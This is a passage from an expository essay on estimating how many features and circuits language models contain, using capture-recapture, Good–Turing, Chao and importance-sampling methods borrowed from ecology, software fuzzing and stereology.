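The oldest of these is the Lincoln–Petersen method. An ecologist catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 80 fish and finds marks on 20. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, she supposes that she marked about a quarter of the fish in the pond, which gives 400. If the catches have sizes n₁ and n₂ and m fish appear in both, the estimate is

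N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

We can treat two SAEs trained with different seeds as two catches in a capture-recapture estimate of the number of features. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate, so we calculated these from Paulo and Belrose's figures. Each Pythia SAE has 32,768 latents, 42% of which appear in both, so the estimate is 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features. Each Llama SAE has 131,072 latents, 30% of which appear in both, so the estimate is 131,072/0.30, or about 437,000. The usual formula gives the Pythia estimate a standard error of only about 390, which makes it look very precise.

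The estimate of 78,000 features is much too low, at least if every unmatched latent counts as a feature. The method assumes that all features are equally easy to catch. Each latent would then have a 58% chance of being absent from any other SAE, and a chance of 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, of being absent from all eight others. In the nine Pythia SAEs, the actual figure was 35%. With 32,768 latents in each SAE, that makes about 103,000 latents that appeared only once, which is already more than the estimated total.

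Unequal chances of being caught always push the estimate down, provided that the catches are independent. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features that every SAE finds and 100,000 that each SAE finds with a chance of 10%. Each SAE will have about 20,000 latents, and two SAEs will share about 11,000 of them, the 10,000 easy ones and 1,000 of the others. The estimate is 20,000 × 20,000/11,000, or about 36,000, when the truth is 110,000. In general, if the chances have a coefficient of variation CV (their standard deviation divided by their mean), the method gives about

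N / (1 + CV²).

The same thing happens when people make lists. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid online workers to name US states. The workers tended to start with large states such as California and New York, or with Alabama, the first in the alphabet. Because the same few answers kept coming back, a method that assumed every state was equally likely to be named would make the list look nearly complete too early.

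The estimate rises when SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose every SAE finds the same 10,000 features and also covers one region with 5,000 latents, placed so that none match across SAEs. Two SAEs of 15,000 latents then share 10,000, and the estimate is 22,500. This is much too high if the region contains 5,000 features, or if it should be counted as a single object. Pooling more SAEs increases the error, because each one adds another 5,000 latents to the list.

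Real SAEs probably have both errors, and nobody knows which is larger. The estimated total also depends on the SAE's training settings. If every feature had the same chance p of turning up in an SAE, the share of latents with a match in two other SAEs would be p², and the estimated total would be the dictionary size divided by p. For Lim and colleagues' dictionaries of 8,192 latents, all trained on the same layer of the same model, this gives about 10,000 features when 64 latents can be active at once and about 44,000 when 256 can.

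### What one more sample would add

It is easier to estimate how many new features the next sample will contain. The usual method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If an ecologist has caught n animals, and f₁ species are represented by exactly one animal each, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

f₁ / n.

We can see why by setting aside one of the n animals. Its species is missing from the rest exactly when the animal is the only one of its species, which is true of f₁ of the n animals. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof that the approach estimates species frequencies nearly as well as a method with prior information about the true frequencies.

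An animal belongs to one species, but a token can activate many of an SAE's thousands of latents. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) adapt the Good-Turing estimator to this case in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*. The formula is the same, except that f₁ is the number of features seen in exactly one of the n samples. It estimates the expected number of new features in the next sample, which can be greater than 1.

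Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 random tokens through an SAE that allows 64 active latents per token, and 5,000 latents are active on exactly one token. She should expect about five new latents (5,000/1,000) on the next token. Ayed and colleagues prove a limit on the average squared error of this estimate, which here means a typical error of at most about 0.36 latents. Their proof assumes that latents activate independently, which is only roughly true.

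With the nine Pythia SAEs as the samples, f₁ is about 103,000 and n is 9, so another SAE should contain about 11,500 latents that none of the earlier ones had. Strictly, setting aside one SAE at a time measures how many latents the ninth added to the other eight, and the tenth should add slightly fewer. This forecast is fairly trustworthy because the seeds are random, so the next SAE should resemble the nine already trained, and because the argument works whether or not unmatched latents are real features. It doesn't give the total, though, since the next 11,500 latents might come from 20,000 that remain or from 20 million.

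A related formula looks further ahead. If the researcher plans to draw t times as many samples as she already has, the expected number of new species is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …,

where f₂ is the number of species seen twice, and so on. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, note that this works well for t up to 1 and can become unstable beyond that. With t at 5, for example, one more species seen three times raises the forecast by 125. Statisticians therefore use smoothed versions, which accept some bias in return for a much smaller variance. With a method of this general kind, researchers estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in his surviving works, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts.

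### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to say something about the total without assuming equal chances. Her Chao2 estimator uses T repeated surveys. If S is the number of species found so far, Q₁ the number found in exactly one survey and Q₂ the number found in exactly two, the estimate is

Ŝ = S + [(T − 1)/T] × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

With two samples of equal size, Chao2 gives the same estimate as Lincoln–Petersen. The first two Pythia SAEs contain about 51,800 distinct features (S), of which about 38,000 appear in only one SAE (Q₁) and about 13,800 appear in both (Q₂), so the formula again gives 78,000. But Chao2 is meant as a lower bound.

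To see why, suppose that feature i has a chance pᵢ of turning up in each survey, independently of the other surveys. The expected numbers of features found never, once and twice are

Q₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ

Q₁ = T Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹

Q₂ = ½ T(T − 1) Σ pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ⁻².

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, tells us that the square of the sum in the second line is at most the product of the sums in the other two. Rearranging gives

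Q₀ ≥ [(T − 1)/T] × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

The two sides are equal when all the pᵢ are equal. Otherwise, apart from chance errors in Q₁ and Q₂, the formula underestimates the number of missing features. A feature that no survey could find adds one to Q₀ and nothing to the right-hand side.

The true number can be far above the bound. Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which a language model was asked "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. It answered Saudi Arabia eight times, two other countries twice each, and three more once each. They suppose that the model had 21 other possible answers, each with a 1% chance. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%, close to the true 21%. Chao's formula for single draws, f₁²/(2f₂), estimates only 2.25 unseen answers, compared with the actual 21.

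In a sample this small, one different answer can change both estimates substantially. If one of the Saudi Arabia answers had instead been a second mention of one of the three rarest countries, the Good–Turing estimate would have been 13% and Chao's formula would have given 0.67 missing answers.

For SAEs, the bound also assumes that the researcher can tell when two SAEs have found the same feature. If two SAEs divide the same plane into different features, Q₁ is too large and Q₂ may be too small, so the "lower bound" can be higher than any sensible count.

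### Why these methods need a model

Training SAEs with random seeds gives each feature an unknown inclusion probability, which depends on how training works and may be zero for some features. Suppose two models differed only in that one had a million extra features that no SAE would ever find. SAEs trained on either model would produce the same dictionaries, so no calculation based on the dictionaries could tell the models apart.

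Every estimate of the total therefore depends on an assumption about the features nobody has seen. Lincoln–Petersen assumes they are as easy to find as the others. Smoothed forecasts far beyond the current sample assume the counts of rare features continue to follow a regular pattern. Chao2 assumes less but gives only a bound. All three are model-based, like Abercrombie's correction for nuclei.

A researcher could still test the methods where the answer is known. She could take a single dictionary, ignore its list of latents, and record which latents are active on a random sample of tokens. She could then use Chao2 to estimate the total number of live latents and compare the estimate with the true number. If the estimate were too low by a factor of ten, she would have good reason to distrust the method on features that no dictionary lists.

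### Undiscovered bugs

Software testers use these estimators for a similar purpose. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to make it fail. If it runs for a week and finds no bug, the tester wants to know how strongly that suggests the program has none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a captured animal and the program's resulting behaviour, such as the path it follows through the code, as the animal's species.

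Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs, and 50 paths have each occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 5 in a million. Böhme applies the same reasoning to bugs. If no input has exposed a bug, the first one would be a new species, so the chance of discovering a new species indicates how much risk remains. He also uses Chao's approach to estimate how many parts of the program the fuzzer could reach, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

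Böhme tested three such methods on six programs, over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The methods' bias was reasonably low and shrank as the fuzzer tried more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. This is encouraging for language models, where testers often adapt their prompts in the same way.

The risk estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer would generate. An attacker who writes inputs by hand may have a much better chance of finding a bug.

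### Theorems that a model hasn't mentioned

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same methods to what language models write. The researchers asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, kept the answers they could verify, and used a smoothed estimator to predict how many different theorems would appear in 100 times as many further answers. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, with an estimated total of 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but had a lower estimated total of 1,064, so counting only the theorems that appeared would have reversed the two models' order.

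Theorems are easier to count than features because people have already agreed on what the theorems are. Li and colleagues treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page of a reference work such as Wikipedia, but no such reference exists for a model's features.

However, the answers aren't independent draws, because a model that has just listed the Pythagorean theorem is unlikely to list it again in the same reply. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing and a version of Chao's estimator to language model outputs, mentions a similar difficulty. Its samples come in groups that share a prompt, and averaging over 150 random orderings smooths the discovery curve but doesn't make the samples independent.

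The estimates also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's 1,189 is an estimate of how many theorems it would eventually name when given this prompt. The estimate leaves out any theorem that GPT-4o can state when asked about a specific topic, such as knots, but would never include in a general list, however many times Li and colleagues repeat the question.

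## Counting circuits

A circuit is a combination of a model's parts, so researchers cannot list the circuits just by listing the parts. Almost any set of connections could be a circuit. Researchers need a rule for which sets qualify before they can count them, and the count depends heavily on that rule.

### What qualifies as a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (blocks that process each token on its own). To test whether a set of edges is enough for a task, they keep those edges and ablate the rest, which means replacing the values that the other edges carry. The replacement can be zero or the value the same edge carries on a slightly different prompt. For example, a sentence about a war that began in 1973 might be changed to say 1901.

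They then compare the subgraph's score on the task with the whole model's. Adding a limit ε to this comparison gives a rule for counting. A subgraph is a circuit for the task if

average over the task's prompts of |model's score − subgraph's score| ≤ ε.

The choice of ε strongly affects what counts as a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits in GPT-2 for the Alice and Bob task, which is to name the person who receives the snack. One circuit of 1,158 edges always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Another, with only three edges, did so 86.7% of the time. The smaller one counts as a circuit if the accuracy threshold is 85%, but not if it is 90%.

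The number of edges in a circuit also depends on the choice of ablation. ACDC, a widely used search program, goes through a model's edges from the output back to the input and removes each one whose ablation makes little difference. Chen and colleagues found that, on the same task and with the same threshold for "little difference", ACDC kept 353 edges on average when it replaced activations with ones from other prompts, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

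In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), whether 12 neurons belong to a small model's circuit for naming capital cities depends on which ablation is used. Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on these neurons even though they carried no visible information about any particular city.

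Researchers also have to decide whether a circuit may contain parts it doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the options with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six nodes compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines all six values with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂.

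There are 64 possible sets of nodes, few enough to check by hand, and 16 of them reproduce the output exactly. The sixth node is always zero, so adding it to a circuit makes no difference. If removing any single node must break the circuit, eight sets remain. One of these consists of the first three nodes, although the second and third cancel and could be removed together. If removing any group of nodes must break the circuit, five sets remain. If only the smallest circuit counts, one set remains, the first node alone.

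Without such a requirement, the count mostly reflects how many useless parts the network has, because each one doubles the count. A network with one circuit and 100 edges that never make any difference would have about 10³⁰ circuits. Published circuits often contain unneeded edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from a known GPT-2 circuit for comparing years, and about 20% from one for the Alice and Bob task, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

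### Networks small enough to enumerate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted circuits by checking every candidate. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR. They ran each possible subgraph on its own and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

Each circuit can be interpreted by assigning every neuron a logic gate (such as AND or OR) that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of how one tiny network computes XOR.

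The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. These figures are lower bounds, because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once. Here, by contrast, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, and then showed no clear change. They had expected the decrease because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so it is hard to tell from these results whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

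The number of explanations can rise while the number of circuits falls. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of explanations from 107,000 to 285,000.

In a pretrained language model, full enumeration is possible only within a small group of parts that somebody has already selected. Yavuz did this for two-step questions. The answer to one was "Scar", and its first step led to "Simba", the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, which made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. The smallest subset that changed the answer to this question had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third.

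Across the three models, the full group changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. Yavuz wrote the questions by hand and chose neurons with strong effects, so the 17 cases can't be used to estimate how common such alternatives are. They do show that the multiple solutions in toy networks have some counterpart in real language models.

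### Why random subgraphs don't help

A graph with E edges has 2^E subgraphs. The XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer has 18 connections and therefore 262,144 subgraphs. With five neurons per layer, it has 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion subgraphs. The graph that Chen and colleagues used for GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has about 32,500 edges, so its number of subgraphs has about 9,800 digits.

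In principle, a researcher could estimate the number of circuits by sampling subgraphs. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include each of the network's E edges, all 2^E subgraphs are equally likely. She can then multiply the share of sampled subgraphs that pass her test for a circuit by 2^E. By the Horvitz–Thompson argument, this estimate is unbiased.

In practice she would almost certainly never find a circuit. A random subgraph has about 16,250 edges and lacks about half the edges of any particular circuit. The chance that it contains every edge of a given 353-edge circuit is 1 in 2³⁵³, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁶. The subgraph could also pass by containing some other circuit, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this is rare too. They compared the known GPT-2 circuits with random ones built from paths through the model. Even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges usually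 matched the model less well than the known circuits did.

Suppose a researcher tests a million random subgraphs and finds that none is a circuit. She can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in a million subgraphs are circuits. But three millionths of 2^32,500 is a number with nearly 9,800 digits, so she has learned almost nothing about the total number of circuits. She could sample promising-looking edges more often and correct for this with importance weights, but she would need a very good way to predict which edges belong together.

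### Counting small patterns

Network scientists have a method that works for much smaller subgraphs, which they call motifs. A motif is a fixed pattern of a few vertices (nodes), such as a triangle of three people who all know one another. To estimate how many triangles a large social network contains, a researcher keeps each person independently with probability p and looks only at the connections among those she kept. A triangle survives if she kept all three of its members, so its inclusion probability is p³. For a motif with k vertices, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

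number of copies in the sample / p^k.

If she keeps a tenth of the people and finds 40 triangles, she estimates 40,000.

The precision depends on how much the triangles overlap. Two copies that share s vertices have 2k − s different vertices between them, so both survive with probability p^(2k − s). Working through the variance gives

Σ (p^(−s) − 1),

summed over all ordered pairs of copies, including each copy paired with itself. If the 40,000 triangles have no members in common, only the pairs of a triangle with itself count. Each adds 999, and the standard error is about 6,300, or 16%. If one very popular person belongs to all 40,000 and they otherwise have no members in common, the standard error is about 120,000, or 300%. Nine times out of ten she leaves that person out and finds no triangles at all.

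*Motif Estimation via Subgraph Sampling* (2020) derives conditions under which the estimate is approximately normally distributed, so that the usual confidence intervals are valid. It also cites a proof that no other method's error shrinks at a faster rate in networks where no vertex has too many connections. *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling* (2018) proposes estimators that outperform Horvitz–Thompson when the researcher sees all the connections of the people she kept, including those to people she left out.

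The same method could count small patterns inside a language model, although nobody appears to have tried it. For example, a researcher might want to know how many pairs of attention heads are strongly connected, by some fixed measure, in a model with 10,000 heads. There are about 50 million pairs. If she keeps each head with a probability of 1 in 10, she has about 500,000 pairs to check. If 60 of those are strongly connected, she estimates that the whole model has 60/0.1², or 6,000, such pairs.

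Whole circuits are harder to count by sampling than small patterns such as triangles. A circuit can have hundreds of edges, so the chance that a sample keeps every part is negligible. A researcher also doesn't know the circuit's shape in advance. She can recognise a triangle by looking at its three members, but to find out whether a subgraph reproduces a behaviour, she has to run it and compare its output with the complete model's.

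### Circuits that a search returns

Researchers normally find circuits with a search program. Nobody knows how likely a search is to return any given circuit, so the results of repeated searches are not a probability sample.

Repeated runs of the same search can find very different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran one search program 20 times on the Alice and Bob task, changing only its random starting point. The circuits averaged 987 edges and were right 99.95% of the time. Together they used 6,560 different edges, of which only 20 appeared in every circuit. ACDC has no random start, but it also gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer.

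They then modified the first program to avoid edges it had already used. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both always right. The circuits shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. They also proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a large network will have many such alternatives. If the output is a sum of contributions from many edges, there are so many possible sets of edges that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total.

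Methods for estimating unseen species don't help much here. The 20 circuits from the random starts are very probably all different. If so, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run returns a new circuit is 20/20, or 100%. Chao's estimate of the total divides by the number of circuits found exactly twice, which is zero. The runs are evidence that there are many circuits, but they don't put an upper limit on the number.

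Which edges seemed essential to the circuits depended on how Chen and colleagues defined the task. The three-edge circuit came from the edges that several circuits had in common, and without those three edges the circuits' accuracy fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. But when Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found good circuits for each that didn't use the three edges.

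### How circuits change with the examples

A circuit search needs example prompts, and different examples can give different circuits. Chen and colleagues found that replacing the names in the prompts (for example, John and Mary with Alice and Bob) changed which edges another search program selected, even though the names make no difference to the task.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains why most search methods have this problem. These methods score each part of the model on each prompt, average the scores over a limited number of prompts, and keep the parts above a cut-off. The scores differ between prompts even when researchers measure them exactly, so the choice of prompts can determine whether a part near the cut-off is kept.

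Better scoring can reduce how much a circuit varies with the prompts used to find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set. Circuits found with a new scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with the standard method, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

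Some of the differences may be real, because a model can handle variants of a task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for different variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variant. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. Edge overlap predicted this poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Counting two circuits as the same whenever their overlap exceeds a threshold would therefore lead to many mistakes.

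The count also depends on how finely circuits are defined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were highly consistent within a task. But removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their parts. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. A researcher who counted one circuit of whole heads and layers per task would therefore mostly be recounting the same parts.

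Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random sampling to make circuits more stable. They delete each example with probability p_del, run the search on the rest, and repeat this with 1,000 random deletions. They keep a part only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for chance. They prove that their decision to keep the part would then stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where

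r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p_del), rounded down.

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With the paper's usual settings for image models, p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one change. With the same τ, covering 59 changes would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is feasible only with a large set.

On three tasks in GPT-2, the stable circuits also had 38% to 75% fewer edges than the standard method's circuits and were equally accurate. On photographs, they were both smaller and more accurate. Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable parts often respond to irrelevant details, such as the wrist in a picture of a watch.

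This is compatible with what Chen and colleagues report. The guarantee means that one procedure will keep returning the same parts when the examples change slightly. A different procedure might still find a completely different circuit that works equally well.

Circuits made of SAE latents are unstable because the latents change with the seed, and also because changing one latent can change which latents are active in the next layer. An attribution graph predicts the effect of such a change, but it normally assumes that the same latents stay active. Li tested this assumption on five pairs of public SAEs. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, because many latents are very close to the cut-off for being active.

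Li's corrected graph, which recomputes which latents are active, reduced the typical error in predicting their values from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair of SAEs (predicting no change gives an error of 1). But when Li put the predicted values back into the model, the corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting how the model's choice between two verb forms would change. A test of a circuit should therefore check the model's output as well as the latents.

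### Counting prompts instead

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by counting prompts instead of circuits. She chooses a search method and a test, draws prompts at random, and estimates the share for which the method returns a circuit that passes the test. Prompts are easy to list and sample, and each one counts as a pass or a fail regardless of how many other circuits would have passed.

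The researcher has to fix the test before she looks at any results. For example, she might require that the circuit use at most 5% of the model's edges, with values from other prompts replacing the missing ones. She might also require that it predict the same next token as the full model on at least 18 of 20 rewordings of the prompt, none of which the search used. She could add that a random subgraph of the same size must fail, since otherwise the test is too easy.

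Suppose she draws 400 prompts at random from a log of a million, and the method returns a passing circuit for 120. Her estimate is 120/400, or 30%. The standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 2.3 percentage points,

so the 95% interval runs from about 25.5% to 34.5%. In the whole log, the method would succeed on about 300,000 prompts, give or take 45,000. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of about a quarter has no such interval, because they didn't draw their prompts at random.

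The researcher has to include failed searches in the total. If the search crashes on 50 of the 400 prompts and she leaves them out, her estimate rises to 34%, although the method hasn't improved. If the search starts from a random point, she should draw a new one for each prompt and accept the first result. Trying several and keeping the best would measure a different method that takes more compute.

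Many search methods need a set of similar prompts, so she might prefer to sample tasks first and then prompts within each task. This can make the interval much wider. Suppose the 400 prompts come from 40 random tasks with ten prompts each, and the method either succeeds on all ten prompts in a task or fails on all ten. She then has only 40 independent results, so the standard error rises to 7.2 points and the interval runs from about 16% to 44%.

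The same prompts can also be used to compare two methods. If a second method passes on 140 of the 400 prompts drawn directly from the log, including 100 of the 120 on which the first one passed, it leads by 5 percentage points. If the second method had been tested on a separate sample of 400, the standard error of this difference would be 3.3 points, and the lead could easily be luck. But because both methods were tested on the same prompts, only the 60 on which they disagreed contribute to the error, which falls to 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the lead is about 1 to 9 points.

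## Sampling guided by a cheap score

Simple random sampling is a slow way to count anything rare, but a quick automatic score can reduce the work. For example, a language model could read the written explanation of every latent in a dictionary and guess whether the latent concerns nerve agents. Many guesses would be wrong, so a researcher shouldn't just add them up. She can use them to choose which latents to check, and base her count only on the ones she has checked herself.

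### Drawing in proportion to the score

The anatomist's four slabs hold 10,000, 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 neurons. Suppose she has time to count only one slab, and picks it with probability proportional to some score. If the scores are exactly proportional to the numbers of neurons, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. She divides her count by the probability of the slab she drew, and gets the true total of 100,000 whichever slab it was. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer (2007) point out in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants* that Horvitz and Thompson had noticed that their estimator has zero variance if the inclusion probabilities are proportional to the values.

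No real score is that good. Suppose hers is cruder and gives the slabs probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Her estimate is then 50,000, about 133,000, 100,000 or 100,000, depending on which slab she draws. The probability-weighted average is still 100,000, and the standard error is about 29,000. If she ignored the score and gave every slab the same probability, the standard error would be about 45,000. A crude score makes her estimate less precise than a perfect one would, but it doesn't bias the count, provided that every slab with neurons in it has some chance of being drawn.

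### The proportionator

Stereologists turned this idea into a method called the proportionator, which they use for cells that are rare or unevenly spread. An anatomist stains the tissue so that the cells she wants take on a particular colour. A program divides the images of her sections into tiles and counts the coloured pixels in each tile. It then lays these counts end to end along a line and marks equally spaced points, starting at a random place. A tile with twice as many coloured pixels takes up twice as much of the line, so it is twice as likely to contain a point. The anatomist counts cells by eye only in the tiles that contain points.

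*The Automatic Proportionator Estimator Is Highly Efficient for Estimation of Total Number* gives an example with 5,000 tiles, of which the anatomist examines 66. One of these has 17 coloured pixels and the points are 343 pixels apart, so the tile's inclusion probability is 17/343, or about 0.05. If she finds two cells in it, they count as 40.3 cells. The program draws the 66 tiles as three independent samples of 22, so she can estimate her error by comparing the three estimates. These are 224, 124 and 214, with a mean of 187 and a coefficient of error (CE) of 17%.

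The first tests on real tissue appear in a patent application by the method's inventors, Gardi, Nyengaard and Gundersen (2010), in *Method for Unbiased Estimation of the Total Amount of Objects*. They compared the proportionator with ordinary systematic sampling, and combined precision and time into one measure:

relative efficiency = (CE² × time) for systematic sampling / (CE² × time) for the proportionator.

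In dog pancreas, where insulin-producing cells make up only about 3% of the tissue, the proportionator needed 11 fields of view instead of 54 and was about 25 times as efficient. For a type of neuron in mouse brain, it took nearly twice as long as systematic sampling because the program was slow to score the images, but its error was so much smaller that it was still nine times as efficient. These estimates are imprecise, as the inventors acknowledge, because each example used two animals or two slides, with two repetitions of each method.

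A later test found a much smaller gain. Keller, Andersen and colleagues (2013), in *Improving efficiency in stereology*, counted the osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) in every field of their mouse-paw slides, then simulated both methods on the complete data. The proportionator was 50% to 90% more time-efficient. I think this is a better guide than the 25-fold figure to what an ordinary study might gain, although the gain may well be larger when the cells are very sparse.

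*The Automatic Proportionator* reports a pilot study of such cells, bone-forming precursors of which a mouse vertebra usually has fewer than 50. The anatomists examined 180 tiles per animal, and the CE averaged about 9% in the untreated mice. The paper contrasts this with the 17% it calculates for ordinary sampling, even if somebody counted all 1,900 tiles in the same sections. This comparison overstates the proportionator's advantage in precision. Counting every tile leaves no error from choosing tiles, so the 17% must come from the choice of sections. The proportionator used those sections too, and its 9% covers only the choice of tiles. Combining the two errors gives about 19%, so the anatomists got almost the same precision as counting every tile while examining about a tenth of them.

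The method's accuracy depends on the stain. A tile with no coloured pixels can never enter the sample, so if the stain misses some cells completely, the count will be too low. If it only marks them faintly, the count stays unbiased but becomes less precise. *Problem with the Proportionator*, a stereology.info page sponsored by a maker of rival software, gives the example of large cells in the cerebellum that usually lie against a light blue background. Where the cut runs at an unusual angle, the background is dark, and a program set to select light blue will seldom choose those darker tiles.

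Gardi and colleagues built in a check for this kind of failure. Since the anatomist knows each tile's inclusion probability, she can use her sample to estimate how precise a simple random sample of the same size would have been. If the proportionator was no more precise, something is probably wrong with the score. The check uses only the tiles she sampled, so it can miss a problem with low-scoring tiles outside the sample.

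### Choosing images to explain a neuron

The closest counterpart in interpretability is *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tests how well a short explanation, such as "lizard", describes what a neuron in an image-recognition model responds to. Earlier studies showed people only the images that activated the neuron most. This paper instead measures the correlation between the neuron's activation and whether the image contains a lizard, over all the images in a large set.

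Calculating the activations takes little compute, but people have to label which images contain lizards. Labelling the whole set with three raters per image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. Uniform sampling doesn't help much, because most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images will contain no lizards about 91% of the time.

The correlation is the average, over all images, of the product āᵢ × c̄ᵢ. Here āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ideal design would draw images in proportion to the size of this product, but c̄ᵢ is what the raters are there to find out. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replaced it with a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They drew images with probability

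qᵢ proportional to |āᵢ × c̄ᵢ(SigLIP) + 0.001|,

and weighted each one by (1/N)/qᵢ, where N is the number of images. This is importance sampling: drawing from a distribution that favours the cases of interest and reweighting each draw to undo the favour.

The constant 0.001 is meant to give every image some chance of being drawn, but it doesn't guarantee this because it is added inside the absolute value. An image whose product was exactly −0.001 would have a probability of zero, and one whose product was very close to −0.001 would have a tiny probability and a very large weight. Adding the constant after taking the absolute value would avoid the problem.

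The test used neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, each paired with the category name that fitted it best. The images came with correct category labels, so the true correlation could be calculated and compared with the estimates from different samples. Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error. The result was similar with real crowd workers, who labelled 300 images for each of five neurons.

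The five neurons had clear concepts, and SigLIP is probably good at recognising the everyday objects in these images. The saving could be much smaller for a concept that SigLIP recognises poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing images by the neuron's activation alone, without a guess about the concept. This did worse than the full method but much better than uniform sampling, so it is a reasonable option when no easily computed guess is available.

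Only part of the calculation is exactly unbiased. The weighted average of the labels is an unbiased estimate of how common the concept is, if every image has some chance of being drawn. The estimate of the standard deviation is on average too low, because it involves taking the square root of an unbiased estimate, although Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The correlation is then calculated by dividing by estimated standard deviations, and a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. For example, if a denominator is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is 2, but 12 divided by it averages 8 rather than 12/2 = 6. This bias shrinks as the sample grows and is usually small compared with the random error.

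In the same study, Oikarinen and colleagues also used SigLIP when combining the answers of different raters, which could cause a bias that adding images wouldn't reduce. They used SigLIP's guess as a starting point, so its mistakes could affect the labels themselves. They also report results without it, and these are often considerably lower. For one method of generating explanations, the average correlation in a second image model was 0.24 with SigLIP's help and 0.15 without. That method had itself used SigLIP to write its explanations, so there was some risk of circularity, but it ranked first out of five either way.

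The main study used 100 neurons drawn at random from each of the two models and showed raters 90 images for each explanation, at a total cost of $720. The score guided only the choice of images. Counting latents in the same way would require a score for each latent.

### A screen for rare latents

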